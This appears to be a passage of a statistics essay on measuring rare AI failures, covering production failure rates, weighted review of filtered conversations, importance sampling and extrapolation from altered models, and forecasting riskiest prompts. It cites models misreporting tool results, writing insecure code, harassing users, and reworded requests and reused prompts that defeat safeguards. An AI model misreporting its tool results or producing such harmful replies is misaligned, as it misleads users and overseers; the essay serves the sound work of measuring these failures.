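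Attacks also differ from most risk factors for disease because someone who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can reuse it and publish it for others. The share of such prompts in real use may then rise very quickly, so a low failure rate in production the previous month would be weak evidence that the current rate is low.

### Using a production rate as an external rate

The observed rates for GPT-5.4 are an AI equivalent of cancer registry rates. In about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026, the graders found misreported tool results in 207 of every 100,000 replies and harassment in 63 of every 100,000.

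Like registry rates, failure rates from real use describe a particular population. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. The rates can also become outdated much faster than cancer rates. For a typical category, the weekly rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release.

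These rates are per reply, and a person may receive thousands of replies. Someone who receives 1,000 in a year would expect about two with misreported tool results, and would have an 87% chance of at least one if every reply carried the same independent risk. But the failures are probably concentrated among people who use tools heavily, so fewer users would be affected. Some published figures don't allow this calculation because they don't include a rate per reply. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 model that found harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers generated five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

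The researcher who collected 1,000 misreported tool results and 1,000 ordinary replies could finish the calculation with a suitable production rate. With GPT-5.4's rate of 207 per 100,000, the chance of misreporting is 0.62% after a tool error and 0.10% otherwise. This assumes that the transcripts came from the same kind of conversations as the production rate, and that the researcher and OpenAI's grader apply the same definition of misreporting. The rate must also come from the model being studied. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 65 per 100,000 would give 0.19% and 0.03%, less than a third of the correct figures for GPT-5.4.

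## Rare AI failures sampled with known probabilities

The researcher with 2,000 transcripts had to borrow a production rate because nobody had recorded how likely each transcript was to enter the collection. Developers who draw their own samples can record these probabilities and use them to estimate the production rate without an outside figure. They can oversample failures as heavily as they like, then weight each observation by one divided by its probability of selection, as the EAGLE analysts did with their controls.

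### Reviewing both sides of a filter

Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of a chatbot's ten million conversations as risky. Reviewers then read random samples of 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each reviewed conversation | 20 | 1,980 |
| Failures found | 50 | 0 |
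| Estimated failures | 1,000 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The weighted estimate is 1,000 in ten million, or 0.01%, which is one-fiftieth as high.

In the last column, the estimate of zero unflagged failures is much less certain than the estimate of 1,000 flagged ones. Finding no failures in 5,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.06% (the 95% limit), or nearly 6,000 failures among all unflagged conversations. Sampling error moves the flagged total only between about 740 and 1,320. The overall failure rate could therefore be several times the estimate, almost entirely because of failures the filter missed.

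*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the general rule for stratified estimates that the variance of the overall estimate is the sum of the groups' variances, each multiplied by the square of that group's share. Here the squared shares are 0.98 and 0.0001.

 The unflagged side therefore dominates the uncertainty, and reviewers should usually spend most of their time there.

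How much time depends on the failure rates. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) uses a rule called Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of reviews proportional to

W × √[P(1 − P)]

where W is the group's share of all conversations and P is its failure rate. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations were a failure, 91% of the reviews should go to the unflagged side. An equal split would be best only if the unflagged rate were about one in a million. Nobody knows P beforehand, so reviewers have to start with a guess or a small pilot sample.

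*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor filter makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people still judge a random sample from each group.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking post has some chance of selection. Weighting the sample could not account for posts that had no chance of being selected.

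Large weights also magnify labelling errors. In the example above, wrongly labelling one unflagged conversation as a failure would add 1,980 failures to the estimate and triple the estimated rate. When Pinterest's figures jump unexpectedly, the team labels the same posts again and sends those that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting the change.

### Failures too rare for a uniform sample

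Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, the method in the filter example, for failures that their replayed conversations would miss. Their uniform sample of about 700,000 real conversations could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000, even assuming their audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, they propose sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They have not yet tested this.

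Suppose one in 10 million conversations contains a failure, and a filter flags 1% of conversations, including 90% of those with failures. A million flagged conversations would contain nine failures on average. Multiplying that rate by 1% gives 0.9 failures per 10 million conversations, close to the true rate.

However, the developer would not know that the filter had caught 90% of the failures. Reviewing another million unflagged conversations would probably reveal none, and finding none is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in a million, 30 times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling can show that a very rare failure happens, and roughly how often in flagged conversations, but it can't easily show that the failure is rare in unflagged ones. Williams and colleagues add that it would also miss failures arising from new abilities that people's earlier conversations don't use.

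### Sampling from an altered model

Researchers can oversample a model's outputs as well as its inputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply one time and a failure the next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output.

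If researchers change these probabilities by a known amount, so that failures become common, they can weight the failures back to the original model. This is importance sampling:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here n is the number of outputs sampled from the altered model, and fᵢ is 1 if output yᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model produces yᵢ with probability p(yᵢ), and the altered model produces it with probability q(yᵢ).

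Suppose the altered model writes a certain insecure line of code 10% of the time and the original model writes it 0.001% of the time. Each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model contains about 100 occurrences, which add up to 0.01 failures, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.001%. Sampling the original model directly would take an average of 100,000 outputs to find one failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

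*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared importance sampling with extrapolation. The study used Qwen3-8B, a small model with publicly available weights, after further training to write secure code. In one task, a sample of 2,000 outputs typically contained no failures, and measuring the failure rates before and after the training took a few hundred thousand outputs. An altered version of the model failed 124 times in 1,024 outputs.

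Their extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the alteration is gradually undone:

ln(original rate) = ln(altered rate) − slope × size of alteration

They estimate the slope from the same 1,024 outputs by averaging how quickly the log probability of each failing output changes with the alteration. In this task the altered rate was 12.1% and the size of the alteration was 4.5 units. A slope of 1.5 per unit would give an original rate of 0.014%, and a slope of 1.8 would give 0.004%, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimated rate more than threefold.

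Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the team had counted directly. Each batch used about 1,000 labelled outputs, and the rates were as low as about 1 in 100,000. Some of the direct counts included only five failures, so they could also be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The 41 estimates exclude one task in which the altered model failed more than half the time. The method now gives no estimate in such cases, but the team added that rule after collecting this task's direct counts. Extrapolation would have overestimated the task's two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71, so including them would make the result 37 of 43.

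The method also needs unlabelled outputs to decide how far to alter the model. For the shorter coding tasks, the team sampled about 36,000 of these in addition to 14,300 labelled ones. The extra sampling is worthwhile when people have to read each output to label it, but less clearly so here, because a program checked the outputs.

### Kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling is unbiased only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. In practice it must produce them often enough to appear in the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues checked this on longer coding tasks by asking what share of the original model's failing programs also appeared among the altered model's failures. The table shows some of their results, with 1 meaning a perfect estimate:

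| Direct rate per 100,000 | Share of failures also seen in altered model | Reweighted/direct | Extrapolated/direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 390 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 9 | 94% | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

Reweighting works well when the two models fail in the same ways, but otherwise it can be wrong by a factor of more than 70, as in the top row. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate, so an auditor could not detect the error from the interval. The auditor also could not calculate the shares in the second column, because that requires the direct counts the method is meant to replace.

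Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, but both can be wrong in the same direction, as in the third row. The second and third rows come from successive versions of a model on the same file-conversion task. Every failure in the direct counts was a program that loaded the file safely but mishandled an error, which the benchmark's security test counted as a failure. The altered model rarely or never wrote such programs, so the slope came mostly from other failures. The good extrapolation in the second row may therefore be partly luck.

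*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) introduced an earlier version of the extrapolation. In a comment on it, a reader gave a simple example in which a model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the alteration makes only "numbskull" more common, the extrapolated insult rate is one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

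The straight line is also an observed pattern that isn't mathematically guaranteed, and it must bend as the failure rate approaches 100%. When Reichherzer and colleagues altered the model by one unit more than their method recommended, only 6 of 35 estimates on the shorter tasks were within a factor of three. When they altered it by two units less than recommended, 29 were within that range, but four targets had no estimate because there were too few failures or the slope was unusable.

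*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model, so it needs no altered model. The method repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in failure, but it may still sample too few failures that begin like ordinary replies.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

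Reichherzer and colleagues' experiments estimated failure rates for fixed prompts. Even a perfect estimate of such a rate would not give the failure rate in production, which also depends on how often people send each prompt. Their formulas do allow for prompts drawn from real use.

The choice of prompt can matter far more than the errors discussed so far. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful reply, the average over all 25 would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the chance with the original wording.

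Importance sampling can also correct for the choice of prompts. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the same formula to inputs, weighting each by its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the test. Developers can do this by sampling prompts from their own logs and recording the probability of drawing each one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different part of the problem by forecasting how likely the worst prompt is to produce the failure when a model receives many more prompts than its developers tested. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the failure and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.

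Suppose the failure probability p is at least 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 1% of prompts and at least 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so shrinking the group tenfold multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If that ratio holds, shrinking the group tenfold twice more gives 3.89, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a failure probability of about 2%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. They assumed that the test prompts came from the same population as deployment prompts, and did not study what happens when the populations differ. Another AI model wrote their misuse prompts, all of which were attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. If one real message in 10,000 were such an attempt, 90,000 attempts would correspond to 900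 million messages.

Even with the right population, a forecast can be wrong. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method usually overestimates the highest risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare and dangerous type of prompt. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which reduced forecast errors in two small experiments.

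If the dangerous type makes up 1 in 30,000 prompts, about three will appear among 90,000. A random sample of 900 has a 97% chance of containing none, even if it comes from the right population.
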